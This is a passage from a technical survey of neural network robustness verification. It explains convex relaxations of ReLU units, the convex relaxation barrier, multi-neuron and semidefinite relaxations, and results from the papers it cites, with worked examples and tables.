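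Overestimates still occur. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of the evaluation literature, describes two recent cases. TRADES, a well-established variant of adversarial training, can mask gradients for certain combinations of batch size, learning rate and the weight given to robustness. Diffusion purification uses an image-generating model to clean each input before classification. Evaluators had computed incorrect gradients through the random cleaning process and had tested each image with only one random run, and both errors inflated the reported robustness. The robustness of versions that take a majority vote over several runs also collapsed under a corrected attack.

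## The limit on relaxing one neuron at a time

The other cause of the gap is loose verifiers. Fast verifiers lose most of their precision at unstable ReLUs, which they replace one at a time with convex regions. Salman and colleagues measured how much precision this approach loses even when every region is as tight as the approach allows. On some small networks, the loss was several times larger than anything an attack had missed.

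### The triangle relaxation

Suppose a verifier has proved that the input z of a ReLU y = max(0, z) stays between l and u over the whole perturbation box. These limits are the unit's intermediate bounds. The unit needs a relaxation only if it is unstable, meaning l < 0 < u.

The graph of such a unit is a bent line that runs from (l, 0) to (0, 0) and then up to (u, u). The smallest convex region containing this line is the triangle with those three points as corners. Its sides give three linear constraints:

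y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

The upper edge of the triangle is the straight line through (l, 0) and (u, u). The triangle is least accurate at the bend. At z = 0 the ReLU outputs 0, but the triangle allows any output up to −ul/(u − l), which is 1 for l = −2 and u = 2. Doubling both bounds doubles this error, so the triangle's accuracy depends on how tight the intermediate bounds l and u are.

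Replacing every unstable ReLU with its triangle relaxation makes all the constraints linear, so a linear program can find the smallest margin that satisfies them. Every real behaviour of the network also satisfies them, so the relaxed minimum is never above the true minimum.

### Cheaper regions and bound propagation

Solving linear programs for a large network is slow. Faster methods keep just one line below and one line above each unstable ReLU. The lower line has the form y ≥ αz, and any slope α from 0 to 1 is valid, because the constraint is a weighted average of y ≥ 0 and y ≥ z. The methods differ in the slope they use:

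- Fast-Lin, which comes from *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*, gives the lower line the same slope as the triangle's upper side.
- CROWN sets α to 0 or 1, whichever leaves the smaller region. DeepPoly, developed separately, produces the same bounds.
- Interval bound propagation keeps only 0 ≤ y ≤ u, with no connection between y and z.

For a unit with l = −1 and u = 3, the regions are as follows.

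| Method | Lower limit on y | Upper limit on y | Area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triangle | 0 and z | 0.75(z + 1) | 1.5 |
| CROWN, DeepPoly | z | 0.75(z + 1) | 2 |
| Fast-Lin | 0.75z | 0.75(z + 1) | 3 |
| Interval bounds | 0 | 3 | 12 |

With a single line on each side, a verifier can work backwards through the network by substitution. It writes the margin as a linear expression in the outputs of the last hidden layer. Wherever an output has a negative coefficient, it substitutes the upper line, and wherever the coefficient is positive, the lower line. The result is a linear expression in that layer's inputs, which are themselves linear in the outputs of the layer before. Repeating the step eventually gives an expression a·x + b in the network's input, and its minimum over the box around an image x₀ is

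a·x₀ + b − ε Σ|aᵢ|.

The procedure does not require a linear program. It also computes the intermediate bounds, treating each hidden unit as if it were the output, so the number of steps grows with the square of the number of layers.

The two-ReLU network from earlier shows what happens. Its margin at T = 2.5 is 2.5 − ReLU(z₁) − ReLU(z₂), with z₁ = x₁ + x₂ and z₂ = x₁ − x₂, and both hidden inputs range from −2 to 2. Both coefficients are negative, so the verifier uses the upper line z/2 + 1 twice:

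2.5 − (z₁/2 + 1) − (z₂/2 + 1) = 0.5 − x₁.

The smallest value is −0.5, at x₁ = 1. The true minimum is 0.5, so the input is robust but the verifier cannot certify it. At the corner x₁ = x₂ = 1, for example, the second unit receives 0 and outputs 0, but its triangle allows an output of 1. The full linear program also gives −0.5 because the lower lines do not affect the minimum here. Interval bounds give −1.5. The input is robust whenever T is above 2, but triangles certify it only when T is above 3, and intervals only when T is above 4.

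The lower line matters when a ReLU has a positive coefficient. For example, 2·ReLU(x) − x equals |x|, so its minimum for x between −1 and 1 is 0. Substituting y ≥ αx gives (2α − 1)x, whose minimum is −|2α − 1|. CROWN allows only α = 0 or α = 1, and both give a bound of −1. Fast-Lin uses α = ½ here and gets the exact answer, although its region is no smaller than CROWN's. The triangle's linear program also gives 0. The tightness of a method with one fixed lower line therefore depends on whether its slope happens to suit the function being bounded. *On Optimizing Back-Substitution Methods for Neural Network Verification* (2022) gives an example where setting the lower slope to 0 throughout the first layer produces the best possible bounds for two units in the next layer but not for a third.

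### One limit for many verifiers

Salman and colleagues placed these methods in a single framework, which keeps the linear layers exact and gives each layer of activation functions a convex lower limit and a concave upper limit over its intermediate bounds. For ReLUs, the tightest limits are the sides of the triangle. Relaxing a whole layer at once over a box of inputs is no tighter, because each ReLU depends only on its own input, so the layer's convex region is the product of the separate triangles. Therefore, no method in the framework can give tighter bounds than the triangle linear program with the best intermediate bounds the framework can provide. Salman and colleagues call this limit the convex relaxation barrier.

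Some verifiers solve a dual problem instead. They replace each constraint with a penalty, equal to its violation times a multiplier, and minimise the margin plus the penalties. Any valid multipliers give a lower bound on the margin, so the verifier can stop at any time and still have a proven bound. Salman and colleagues proved that the best multipliers give exactly the same value as the relaxed problem.

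Salman and colleagues proved that applying Lagrange multipliers to the original network, without relaxing its ReLUs, has the same limit. Once the multipliers are fixed, the problem separates into one minimisation per unit, of μz − λ·ReLU(z) over z between l and u. This expression is linear in the pair (z, ReLU(z)), so its minimum over the ReLU's bent line is the same as its minimum over the triangle around that line.

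The framework does not cover verifiers that use semidefinite programming, complete verifiers, or randomised smoothing. Semidefinite relaxations can account for interactions between units in a layer, but the triangle relaxation can be tighter for a layer with a single unit.

### Where the precision goes

Salman and colleagues list three sources of looseness, and small examples make each of them visible.

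All the error in the two-ReLU network comes from using box domains. The triangles cover every combination of z₁ and z₂ between −2 and 2, including z₁ = z₂ = 2, which no input produces. The combinations that do occur fill a diamond with corners (2, 0), (0, 2), (−2, 0) and (0, −2). Over the diamond, the tightest concave upper bound on the sum of the two ReLUs is 1 + x₁, which gives the exact maximum of 2. Over the full square, the tightest such bound is 2 + x₁, which gives a maximum of 3.

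Intermediate bounds also accumulate error from layer to layer. Suppose the network had another unit with input ReLU(z₁) + ReLU(z₂) − 2.5. This input never exceeds −0.5, so the unit always outputs 0. But the triangles in the previous layer allow an input of up to 0.5, so the verifier must treat the unit as unstable. It then allows outputs of up to 0.5, and this error carries into the next layer's bounds.

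Every unstable unit loses some precision, because the triangle bounds its output using only z, the sum of its inputs, and not the inputs themselves. Take a unit that adds n inputs, each between −1 and 1, where n is even. If half of the inputs are 1 and the other half are −1, then z = 0 and the real output is 0, but the triangle allows an output of n/2. A convex region defined over all n inputs could rule out everything except 0 at this point. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (Tjandraatmadja, Anderson and colleagues, 2020) proves that the difference between the two kinds of region can grow in proportion to the number of inputs, and uses the tighter kind to get past the limit. The limit therefore applies to relaxing each unit as a function of one number, not to every method that handles units separately.

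### Measuring the barrier

To measure the limit, Salman and colleagues built a verifier called LP-ALL. For each image, it goes through the network layer by layer and solves linear programs for the lowest and highest possible input of every hidden unit. It then uses those bounds to solve one more program for each rival class. They estimate that verifying ten images on a network with 10,000 units takes roughly 100,000 linear programs, or about 11 days on one processor at ten seconds per program. The whole study took more than 22 CPU-years on a cluster of 1,000 machines.

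They compared LP-ALL with LP-GREEDY, a fast method by Wong and Kolter whose bounds equal Fast-Lin's. They also ran PGD and a complete verifier based on mixed-integer linear programming (MILP), which left some images undecided because of its one-hour limit.

The results below are errors on the MNIST test set, so the attack gives the lower bound. Each network has two hidden layers of 100 units. Salman and colleagues trained some normally, some on PGD examples, and some by certified training on an LP-GREEDY-type bound. For the last two groups, the radius is the same in training and testing.

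| Training | ε | No attack | PGD | MILP lower | MILP upper | LP-ALL | LP-GREEDY |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 0.03 | 1.53% | 4.17% | 4.18% | 5.78% | 10.04% | 13.40% |
| Adversarial | 0.05 | 1.62% | 6.06% | 6.11% | 11.38% | 23.29% | 33.09% |
| Adversarial | 0.1 | 3.33% | 15.86% | 16.25% | 34.37% | 61.59% | 71.34% |
| Normal | 0.02 | 2.05% | 10.06% | 10.16% | 13.48% | 26.41% | 35.11% |
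| Normal | 0.03 | 2.05% | 20.37% | 20.43% | 48.67% | 65.70% | 75.85% |
| Normal | 0.05 | 2.05% | 53.37% | 53.37% | 94.04% | 97.95% | 99.39% |
| Certified | 0.1 | 4.09% | 13.39% | 14.45% | 14.45% | 17.24% | 18.32% |
| Certified | 0.2 | 15.72% | 33.85% | 36.33% | 36.33% | 37.50% | 41.67% |
| Certified | 0.3 | 39.22% | 57.29% | 59.85% | 59.85% | 60.17% | 66.85% |
| Certified | 0.4 | 67.97% | 81.85% | 83.17% | 83.17% | 83.62% | 87.89% |

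Salman and colleagues also report results for a network with one hidden layer of 500 units, which they label as adversarially trained. These results repeat figures that Tjeng and colleagues give for a network trained with a semidefinite-programming certificate, so the label is in doubt and the results cannot support a claim about adversarial training.

The MILP columns make it possible to divide the gap between PGD and LP-ALL. The MILP lower bound minus the PGD error is the least that PGD can have missed. The LP-ALL error minus the MILP upper bound is the least that LP-ALL can have lost through looseness. Whatever remains is unresolved. The results, in percentage points, are:

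| Training | ε | PGD to LP-ALL gap | Missed attacks, at least | Looseness, at least | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 0.03 | 5.87 | 0.01 | 4.26 | 1.60 |
| Adversarial | 0.05 | 17.23 | 0.05 | 11.91 | 5.27 |
| Adversarial | 0.1 | 45.73 | 0.39 | 27.22 | 18.12 |
| Normal | 0.02 | 16.35 | 0.10 | 12.93 | 3.32 |
| Normal | 0.03 | 45.33 | 0.06 | 17.03 | 28.24 |
| Normal | 0.05 | 44.58 | 0.00 | 3.91 | 40.67 |
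| Certified | 0.1 | 3.85 | 1.06 | 2.79 | 0 |
| Certified | 0.2 | 3.65 | 2.48 | 1.17 | 0 |
| Certified | 0.3 | 2.88 | 2.56 | 0.32 | 0 |
| Certified | 0.4 | 1.77 | 1.32 | 0.45 | 0 |

For the adversarially trained network at ε = 0.1, LP-ALL certified 38.41% of the test images, while the complete verifier proved that at least 65.63% were robust. Looseness accounts for at least 60% of the gap between attacked and certified accuracy, and possibly 99%, depending on how many of the unresolved 18.12% of images are robust. For the normally trained network at ε = 0.05, nearly all of the gap is unresolved, so looseness could account for anywhere from 9% to 100% of it.

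Certified training reverses the pattern at large radii. At ε = 0.3, attacks that PGD missed account for 2.56 points of the 2.88-point gap, or about 89%, while LP-ALL comes within a third of a point of the exact error. However, this network misclassifies 39.22% of unaltered images.

Comparing LP-ALL with LP-GREEDY shows how much a verifier can gain by using the framework as well as possible. On the adversarially trained network at ε = 0.1, LP-GREEDY had at least 36.97 points of looseness, and LP-ALL removed 9.75 of them. On the certified network at ε = 0.3, LP-ALL removed 6.68 of 7.00 points. Implementing the same relaxation better would therefore help little on the first network, and almost no looseness remains to be removed on the second.

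#### Larger networks

The complete verifier could not handle larger networks, so Salman and colleagues instead estimated the largest radius at which an image has no adversarial example. They used PGD for an upper bound and each verifier for a lower bound, on ten images per dataset. They report that on MNIST, PGD's bound was 1.5 to 5 times the certified one for networks with normal or adversarial training, and less than 1.5 times for networks with certified training. On CIFAR-10, LP-ALL's bound was below PGD's by a median of 25% to 52%, depending on which of the 12 networks was tested.

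The shortfall was larger for deeper networks. Among adversarially trained MNIST networks with 100 units per layer, the median shortfall was 33% with two hidden layers and 64% with nine. Errors that build up from layer to layer would produce this pattern, but the networks also differ in their weights, and part of the shortfall may come from adversarial examples that PGD missed. In the network with nine layers of 500 units, the average certified radius was 0.021 under LP-GREEDY and 0.029 under LP-ALL, while the average upper bound from PGD was 0.129.

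The measurements support the claim that a large gap remains after LP-ALL, but they are too coarse to rank the linear-programming methods when the differences are small. They cover only ten images, and the search for the LP-ALL radius stopped at a precision of 5% of the LP-GREEDY radius. Several of the reported improvements are no larger than that.

### Can optimised slopes beat LP-ALL?

α-CROWN, a method from Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Fast and Complete*, treats the lower slopes as adjustable parameters. Any slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so the verifier can improve the slopes by gradient steps and stop whenever it likes. In the |x| example, the bound −|2α − 1| rises from −1 to 0 as α moves from 0 to ½. With the same intermediate bounds, the best slopes give the same answer as the triangle's linear program, and the calculation runs efficiently on graphics processors.

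Xu and colleagues go further and state that their bounds can be tighter than those of a linear program. The intermediate bounds also depend on slopes, and α-CROWN can optimise these bounds together with the final one. A linear program that uses fixed intermediate bounds from a fast method keeps the wide triangles they produce. α-CROWN can therefore give tighter bounds than such a program, which Salman and colleagues tested under the name LP-LAST.

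α-CROWN cannot beat LP-ALL, though, and the reason follows from how triangles nest. In the first hidden layer, both methods have exact intermediate bounds, because the inputs there are linear functions of the box. Suppose α-CROWN's bounds are no tighter than LP-ALL's up to some layer. Wider intermediate bounds give larger triangles that contain the smaller ones, so a linear program with α-CROWN's triangles does no better than one with LP-ALL's. α-CROWN in turn does no better than the linear program with its own triangles. Its bounds for the next layer are therefore no tighter than LP-ALL's either, and the argument repeats up to the final margin. Optimising everything jointly does not change this, because tighter intermediate bounds never make the final bound worse.

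Zhao, Hijazi and colleagues (2024) reach the same conclusion in *Bound Tightening using Rolling-Horizon Decomposition for Neural Network Verification*. They describe the barrier as the tightness reached by solving a linear program for each bound in turn, as LP-ALL does, and say that α-CROWN can match this tightness but not exceed it. An α-CROWN run may fall short of the limit if its gradient steps stop early.

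Zhao and colleagues also measured intermediate bounds on 85 verification problems for MNIST networks with three to seven layers. They compared fast methods with their own, which solves small mixed-integer programs over a few layers at a time and represents the ReLUs in each group of layers exactly.

| Method | Average width of intermediate bounds | Average number of unstable units, of about 756 |
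|---|---|---|
| Interval bounds | 2,028.35 | 633.53 |
| CROWN | 96.16 | 301.56 |
| α-CROWN | 53.52 | 269.35 |
| Mixed-integer programs over a few layers | 12.38 | 101.78 |

The mixed-integer bounds are sound, so at least 62% of the units that α-CROWN left as unstable were actually always active or always inactive. Triangles on those units add unnecessary error. Zhao and colleagues did not run LP-ALL, so the table does not show how much of the difference between 53.52 and 12.38 comes from imperfect slopes and how much from the barrier. Their method also took far more compute, using 512 processor threads and up to a minute per layer.

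### Functions that no network makes exact

The certified networks show that looseness depends on the weights. It can differ even between networks that compute the same function. For example, |x| can also be written as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), and in this form a lower slope of 0 for both units gives the exact minimum of 0. If every function has some network that a verifier can bound exactly, training only has to find that network.

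Baader, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations*, studied this question for functions made of finitely many linear pieces. They call an analysis precise if it gives the exact minimum and maximum on every box of inputs. For functions of one variable the answers are encouraging:

- Interval bounds can be precise for any function that only rises or only falls. An earlier result rules this out for |x|, whichever network computes it.
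- Bounds of the CROWN type, with the lower slope always 0 or always 1, can also be precise for any convex function, as can the triangle.
- The triangle is precise for many more networks. Within a standard family of one-layer networks for a convex function, it works for every member, and the size of the family doubles with each additional bend in the function. With the lower slope always 0, exactly one network of a closely related form works.

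With two variables, the triangle already fails on max(x, y). The obvious network is y + ReLU(x − y). On the square where x and y both range from 0 to 1, the ReLU's input ranges from −1 to 1, and the triangle's upper line gives

y + (x − y + 1)/2 = (x + y + 1)/2,

which reaches 3/2 at x = y = 1. The true maximum is 1. No difficult computation is involved, because max(x, y) rises in both variables and its maximum over any box is its value at the upper corner.

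Baader and colleagues prove that no other finite ReLU network does better in this sense. Such a network is linear on each of finitely many regions of the plane, so some point on the line x = y has a small neighbourhood where every ReLU either keeps its state or switches exactly on that line. Within this neighbourhood, they replace the network with a single-ReLU network that computes the same function, and they show that the replacement's triangle bounds are at least as tight. The replacement has to be y + ReLU(x − y), whose bound is too high. The triangle is the tightest relaxation of a ReLU as a function of one number, so the result also covers CROWN, Fast-Lin and interval bounds.

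The theorem rules out exact bounds on every box, but it allows very small errors. For y + ReLU(x − y) on a square along the line x = y, the upper bound is too high by half the side of the square, so the error shrinks with the square. Baader and colleagues also cite an earlier theorem that, for any continuous function on a bounded region and any tolerance, some network has interval bounds that are correct to within that tolerance on every box. The impossibility result therefore does not by itself explain the 27 points of looseness on the adversarially trained network. A network with much less looseness may exist for the same task, though neither theorem gives a way to train one.

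*Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (Mao, Zhang and Vechev, 2024) reports that relaxing all the units of a layer together can bound max(x, y) exactly but does not remove the problem for every network.

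## Relaxing several neurons together

The triangle relaxation gives a margin of −0.5 for the two-ReLU network at T = 2.5, although the true minimum is 0.5. It lets the hidden inputs z₁ = x₁ + x₂ and z₂ = x₁ − x₂ vary independently, and one more fact about them removes the error. For any two numbers, |x₁ + x₂| + |x₁ − x₂| is twice the larger of |x₁| and |x₂|, so inside the box

|z₁| + |z₂| ≤ 2.

A ReLU never outputs more than the absolute value of its input, so ReLU(z₁) + ReLU(z₂) ≤ 2 as well. The margin is therefore at least 2.5 − 2 = 0.5, and this bound is exact.

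A linear program needs this fact as a linear constraint. Write y₁ and y₂ for the two outputs. Since ReLU(z) = (z + |z|)/2,

y₁ + y₂ ≤ (z₁ + z₂)/2 + 1.

Adding the upper sides of the two triangles gives only the upper bound (z₁ + z₂)/2 + 2. The joint constraint's bound is lower by 1 everywhere, and no constraint on a single ReLU and its own input can express it. Relaxations that contain such joint constraints are called multi-neuron relaxations.

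### Why the exact joint region costs too much

Suppose a verifier has a convex region S that contains every input a layer of n ReLUs can receive. Each on/off pattern of the ReLUs corresponds to a piece of S on which the layer is linear. The tightest convex relaxation of the layer is the convex hull of all the pieces, which is the smallest convex region that contains them. If all n units are unstable, there can be 2ⁿ pieces, or about 10³⁰ when n = 100.

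Computing a hull takes a lot of computation even when there are few pieces. According to *PRIMA* (Müller, Makarchuk and colleagues, 2021), the running time of the best exact methods grows like v^⌊d/2⌋ for v corner points in d dimensions. A group of k ReLUs needs 2k dimensions, one for each input and one for each output, so the running time grows like v^3 for three ReLUs and v^100 for 100. The number of corner points v can itself grow exponentially with the number of units. Practical methods all keep only part of the exact description of the region, and they differ in which part they keep.

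### Small groups of units

Singh, Ganvir and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond the Single Neuron Convex Barrier for Neural Network Certification*, keep the exact region for small groups. Their verifier, kPoly, processes a layer in four steps:

1. It divides the unstable units into groups of k, placing units with large triangles together.
2. It uses DeepPoly to bound every sum of the group's inputs in which each coefficient is −1, 0 or 1. This gives 3ᵏ − 1 constraints: 8 for two units, 26 for three and 242 for five.
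3. It cuts the resulting region into 2ᵏ pieces by the signs of the inputs and computes the convex hull of the pieces.
4. It adds the hull's constraints to a linear program for the margin.

For the two-ReLU network, step 2 gives the diamond |z₁| + |z₂| ≤ 2, and step 3 gives the joint constraint above. Singh and colleagues use the same hidden layer in an example with output y₁ + 2y₂. Triangle relaxations give an upper bound of 5 on this output, while kPoly gives 4, the true maximum.

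Exact hulls are practical to compute for two or three units. For a group of five, kPoly computes the hull of each of the ten possible triples and imposes all their constraints together. The result is looser than the exact hull of the five but tighter than using separate triples.

The gain can be very large on a deep network. Singh and colleagues passed a box of radius 0.015 through an MNIST network with nine layers of 200 units and measured the volume of the resulting output box. The volume was 4.5 × 10¹⁴ with the single-neuron triangle relaxation, 5.1 × 10⁷ when neurons were relaxed in pairs, and 3.0 × 10⁵ when they were relaxed in triples. The network has ten outputs, so triples reduced the volume by a factor of about eight per output compared with triangles.

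kPoly puts each unit in only one group, so it never relates two units from different groups. PRIMA uses overlapping groups, typically of three to five units. Checking every group would take too long, since a layer of 100 units has 161,700 triples. Müller and colleagues therefore divide the layer into larger sets, choose groups inside each set and limit how many units two groups may share.

PRIMA can process up to 100 times as many groups as earlier methods because it approximates hulls instead of computing them exactly. Like kPoly, it splits the input region by sign, but it then adds the ReLU outputs one at a time and takes a hull after each, so many of the hulls have fewer dimensions. The approximation may miss some constraints, but this only makes the region larger, so the result stays sound. It is exact in up to three dimensions, and its running time grows polynomially with the number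 of constraints and corners.

### One unit over all its inputs

A verifier can also use dependencies without grouping any units. Tjandraatmadja and colleagues compute the convex hull of a ReLU's output together with all the inputs x₁, …, xₙ to its weighted sum z, where each input has its own lower and upper bounds.

For each input i, let aᵢ be the end of its range that makes wᵢxᵢ smallest and cᵢ the end that makes it largest. For a set I of inputs, let ℓ(I) be the value of z when the inputs in I sit at aᵢ and all the others at cᵢ. The upper limits on the ReLU's output y are

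y ≤ Σ wᵢ(xᵢ − aᵢ) + ℓ(I) · (x_h − a_h)/(c_h − a_h), summed over i in I,

with one inequality for every set I and further input h such that ℓ(I) ≥ 0 and moving h to a_h as well would make z negative.

In the two-ReLU network, these inequalities include y₁ ≤ 1 + x₂ and y₂ ≤ 1 − x₂. Adding them gives y₁ + y₂ ≤ 2, and again the exact margin of 0.5. Although no constraint involves both ReLUs, the inequalities capture the conflict between them because each contains x₂ explicitly. The triangle constraints include x₂ only through z₁ and z₂.

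The relaxation also gives the exact maximum of max(x, y) = y + ReLU(x − y) over the unit square, which is 1, whereas the triangle gives 3/2. It bounds the ReLU by ReLU(x − y) ≤ x and ReLU(x − y) ≤ 1 − y, and adding y to both sides of the second inequality gives max(x, y) ≤ 1.

A unit with 100 inputs can have up to about 5 × 10³⁰ of these inequalities, but a verifier doesn't have to list them. Given a proposed solution of the linear program, it sorts the inputs by how far each has moved from aᵢ towards cᵢ and adds them to I in that order, stopping before the one that would make z negative. That input is h, and the resulting inequality is the one the solution violates most. Tjandraatmadja and colleagues also give a version that runs in time proportional to n.

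They built two verifiers on this procedure. OptC2V solves the triangle linear program, then adds the most violated inequality for every earlier unit and solves again, repeating this step three times for each bound. FastC2V uses back-substitution instead. After one pass it reconstructs the point that produced the bound, replaces the upper line of each unit with its most violated inequality and makes another pass.

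Tjandraatmadja and colleagues still call the relaxation single-neuron because each constraint covers one ReLU and the sum it takes as input, but Mao and colleagues classify almost the same construction as multi-neuron because its constraints involve several units of the previous layer.

Each approach can fail where the other succeeds. Suppose a layer of always-active units stores z₁ + 2 and z₂ + 2, and the next layer subtracts 2 and applies the two ReLUs. Each ReLU now has a single input, so the inequalities of Tjandraatmadja and colleagues reduce to triangles and the margin returns to −0.5, unless the verifier merges the two layers first. kPoly still finds the diamond and the exact margin. For y + ReLU(x − y), only one unit is unstable, and Mao and colleagues point out that kPoly's grouping then gives 3/2, the same value as the triangle, however large k is.

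The extra inequalities also slow down general-purpose linear-programming software. In *Scaling the Convex Barrier with Sparse Dual Algorithms*, De Palma, Behl and colleagues (2021) wrote two dual solvers for graphics processors. One keeps multipliers for a small, growing set of inequalities, and the other covers the full family with memory proportional to the size of the network. They report better bounds than off-the-shelf software in about a tenth of the time. They also found that the relaxation can be looser than the triangle if the verifier drops the intermediate bounds on z, because the bounds on the separate inputs may allow a wider range for z than the verifier has already proved.

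### Semidefinite relaxations

Semidefinite relaxations replace y = ReLU(z) with the equivalent quadratic conditions y ≥ 0, y ≥ z and y² = yz. The verifier puts 1, the network's inputs and all the unit outputs into one vector and considers the matrix of all pairwise products of its entries. It then allows any matrix that satisfies the conditions and is positive semidefinite, as every true matrix of products is. Because the matrix contains an entry for y₁y₂, the relaxation relates units to each other without the verifier having to choose groups of them.

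In the two-ReLU network, let s = y₁ + y₂ and d = y₁ − y₂. Adding the conditions y₁² = y₁z₁ and y₂² = y₂z₂ gives

s² + d² = 2(x₁s + x₂d) ≤ 2s + 2|d|,

which rearranges to (s − 1)² + (|d| − 1)² ≤ 2. Therefore s is at most 1 + √2, or about 2.41. The semidefinite relaxation gives exactly this limit, so the margin at T = 2.5 is at least 0.09 and the verifier certifies the input. It would certify any T above 2.41, whereas triangles need T above 3 and the exact condition is T above 2.

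The semidefinite relaxation is slow because its matrix is large, with more than 23 million entries for a network with 4,852 units. Singh and colleagues note that semidefinite relaxations are not the tightest joint relaxation and did not scale to the large networks in their experiments.

*SDP-CROWN* (2025) uses semidefinite relaxations to improve the linear bounds in back-substitution. It runs on models with 65,000 neurons and over 2 million parameters, and outperformed the leading verifiers for ℓ2 perturbations. For a network with one neuron and an ℓ2 ball centred at zero, its bounds can be up to √n times tighter than those from ordinary bound propagation. This factor is plausible because the corners of the smallest box around an n-dimensional ℓ2 ball are √n times as far from the centre as the ball's surface. The ℓ∞ ball is already a box, so the advantage does not automatically carry over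 to the attacked and certified accuracies compared here.

### How much of the gap closes

Tjandraatmadja and colleagues ran their verifiers on the networks that Singh and colleagues had used and also attacked them, so the gap can be measured. One of these networks is a three-layer convolutional CIFAR-10 classifier with 4,852 units, trained on PGD examples. They evaluated it on the first 1,000 test images at radius ε = 2/255, and its attacked accuracy was 48.2%. "Triangle linear program" below is the same approach as LP-ALL, which gives the tightest bounds that triangle relaxations allow.

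| Verifier | Certified accuracy | Remaining gap, in points | Share of the triangle gap closed | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepPoly | 35.9% | 12.3 | – | 2.8 |
| Triangle linear program | 37.3% | 10.9 | 0% | 38.1 |
| FastC2V | 39.0% | 9.2 | 16% | 15.3 |
| OptC2V | 39.8% | 8.4 | 23% | 104.8 |
| kPoly | 39.9% | 8.3 | 24% | 86 |

The kPoly figures come from Singh and colleagues, who used a different machine, so the times are only roughly comparable. The one-image difference between kPoly and OptC2V is not meaningful, particularly because Tjandraatmadja and colleagues set small values in the convolutional networks to zero to avoid numerical problems in the linear programs. The attack used 20 steps and ten random starts per image. A stronger attack might lower the attacked accuracy below 48.2%, which would shrink the gap and raise the shares in the table.

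FastC2V is the most useful verifier here for the compute it uses. It certified more images than the triangle linear program in less than half the time, using only one upper and one lower line per unit. But about three quarters of the gap remains after the strongest joint relaxation.

The same experiments covered networks without adversarial training, where the gaps were wider.

| MNIST network | Units | ε | Attacked | Triangles | kPoly | OptC2V | Gap closed by kPoly | Gap closed by OptC2V |
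|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six layers, normal training | 1,210 | 0.015 | 90.1% | 34.4% | 57.4% | 60.1% | 41% | 46% |
| Nine layers, normal training | 1,810 | 0.015 | 91.1% | 30.7% | 50.6% | 52.8% | 33% | 37% |
| Small convolutional, normal training | 3,604 | 0.12 | 74.6% | 24.2% | 34.7% | 43.6% | 21% | 38% |
| Large convolutional, certified training | 34,688 | 0.3 | 83.1% | 74.3% | 73.6% | 77.1% | none | 32% |

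On the last network, kPoly certified fewer images than triangles alone. A joint relaxation can't be looser than triangles given the same intermediate bounds, but the two methods used different bounds. The triangle linear program recomputed every intermediate bound, while kPoly took its bounds for the convolutional networks from DeepPoly and used joint constraints only for the final margin. kPoly also used plain triangles in the first three layers of this network. On the small convolutional MNIST network, Singh and colleagues ran kPoly with and without joint constraints on the first 100 images, and the joint constraints raised the number certified from 20 to 35. Choosing the groups at random instead of by triangle size gave 34, so the choice of groups mattered little.

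Singh and colleagues also tested a PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network with 62,464 units at ε = 2/255. It classified 63.1% of the images correctly without perturbation. DeepPoly certified 42.1% in 43 seconds per image, and kPoly certified 45.9% in 346 seconds. They report no attack result, but attacked accuracy cannot exceed 63.1%, so kPoly closed at least 18% of the gap between attacked accuracy and DeepPoly's certified accuracy. kPoly's gain over the full triangle linear program would probably be smaller. On a 107,496-unit residual network with certified training, at ε = 8/255, kPoly certified 245 of 1,000 images, only two more than DeepPoly.

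Müller and colleagues report that PRIMA certified up to 14% more images than earlier methods on the ReLU networks they tested. The share of the gap this closed can't be calculated without the attacked accuracy of the network with the 14% improvement.

### Where layer-by-layer relaxations stop

Larger groups are not guaranteed to close the rest of the gap. Mao and colleagues proved that even an idealised verifier that computes the exact convex hull of every layer, however much computation that takes, is incomplete.

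Their proof uses a network with a single input x between −1 and 1. The first hidden layer computes u₁ = ReLU(x + 1) and u₂ = ReLU(x). As x rises from −1 to 1, the point (u₁, u₂) moves from (0, 0) to (1, 0) and then turns towards (2, 1). The rest of the network computes

2K · (|u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − ½|)

for some positive K, using two ReLUs for each absolute value. On the bent path, the smallest value is K. Any convex region that contains the path also contains the point (1, ½), halfway between its ends, where the output is 0. The verifier therefore reports a minimum of 0 or less.

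The later layer cannot correct this error, because its constraints link its own units to u₁ and u₂ but not to x, and they must allow every pair (u₁, u₂) that the earlier layer's constraints allow. Since K can be any positive number, the error can be arbitrarily large. Simply multiplying a network's output by a constant can enlarge an error, so Mao and colleagues also proved a relative version, in which the verifier's range for the output can be wider than the true range by any chosen factor.

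A natural response is to relax several consecutive layers together. If this window covers the whole small network above, the bound is exact. Mao and colleagues defeat any shorter window by inserting, between the two halves of the network, layers that copy their input unchanged. The function stays the same, but once there are at least as many copying layers as layers in the window, no constraint connects the two halves directly. The network above has five layers if linear and ReLU steps are counted separately. Adding 55 copying layers brings the total to 60, so a window that covers 90% of the depth spans 54 layers, which is too few to connect the halves. The same argument works for every fixed fraction below 100%.

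#### Rewriting the network

Copying layers make a network harder to bound without changing its function, and other additions make it easier. Let m and M be the true minimum and maximum of an output f over the allowed inputs. Mao and colleagues append

g = m + ReLU(f − m) − ReLU(f − M),

which equals f at every allowed input. A layer-wide relaxation keeps the difference between the two ReLUs between 0 and M − m, so its bounds for g are exactly m and M, no matter how loose its bounds for f were. This cannot serve as a verification method, since building g requires the answer in advance. It does prove that for every continuous function made of finitely many linear pieces, and every bounded input region with flat sides, some network exists that a layer-wide relaxation bounds exactly.

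Mao and colleagues contrast this with the theorem of Baader and colleagues that no ReLU network for max(x, y) has triangle bounds that are exact on every box. The contrast is weaker than it looks, because the appended layer is designed for only one region. On a single region, even interval bounds become exact if the network limits its output from above and then from below. For example, on the unit square, both f = y + ReLU(x − y) and ReLU(1 − ReLU(1 − f)) compute max(x, y). Interval bounds give f a range from 0 to 2, but they give the second network the exact range, 0 to 1.

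The network y + ReLU(x − y) separates the two kinds of relaxation. Its output is a linear function of y and the ReLU, so a verifier that uses the convex hull of x, y and the ReLU's output gets exact bounds on every box. Mao and colleagues extend the construction to the maximum of any number of inputs between 0 and 1. They take the maximum of two inputs, compare the result with the next input, and so on, and one jointly relaxed ReLU per layer is enough.

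#### The "universal convex barrier"

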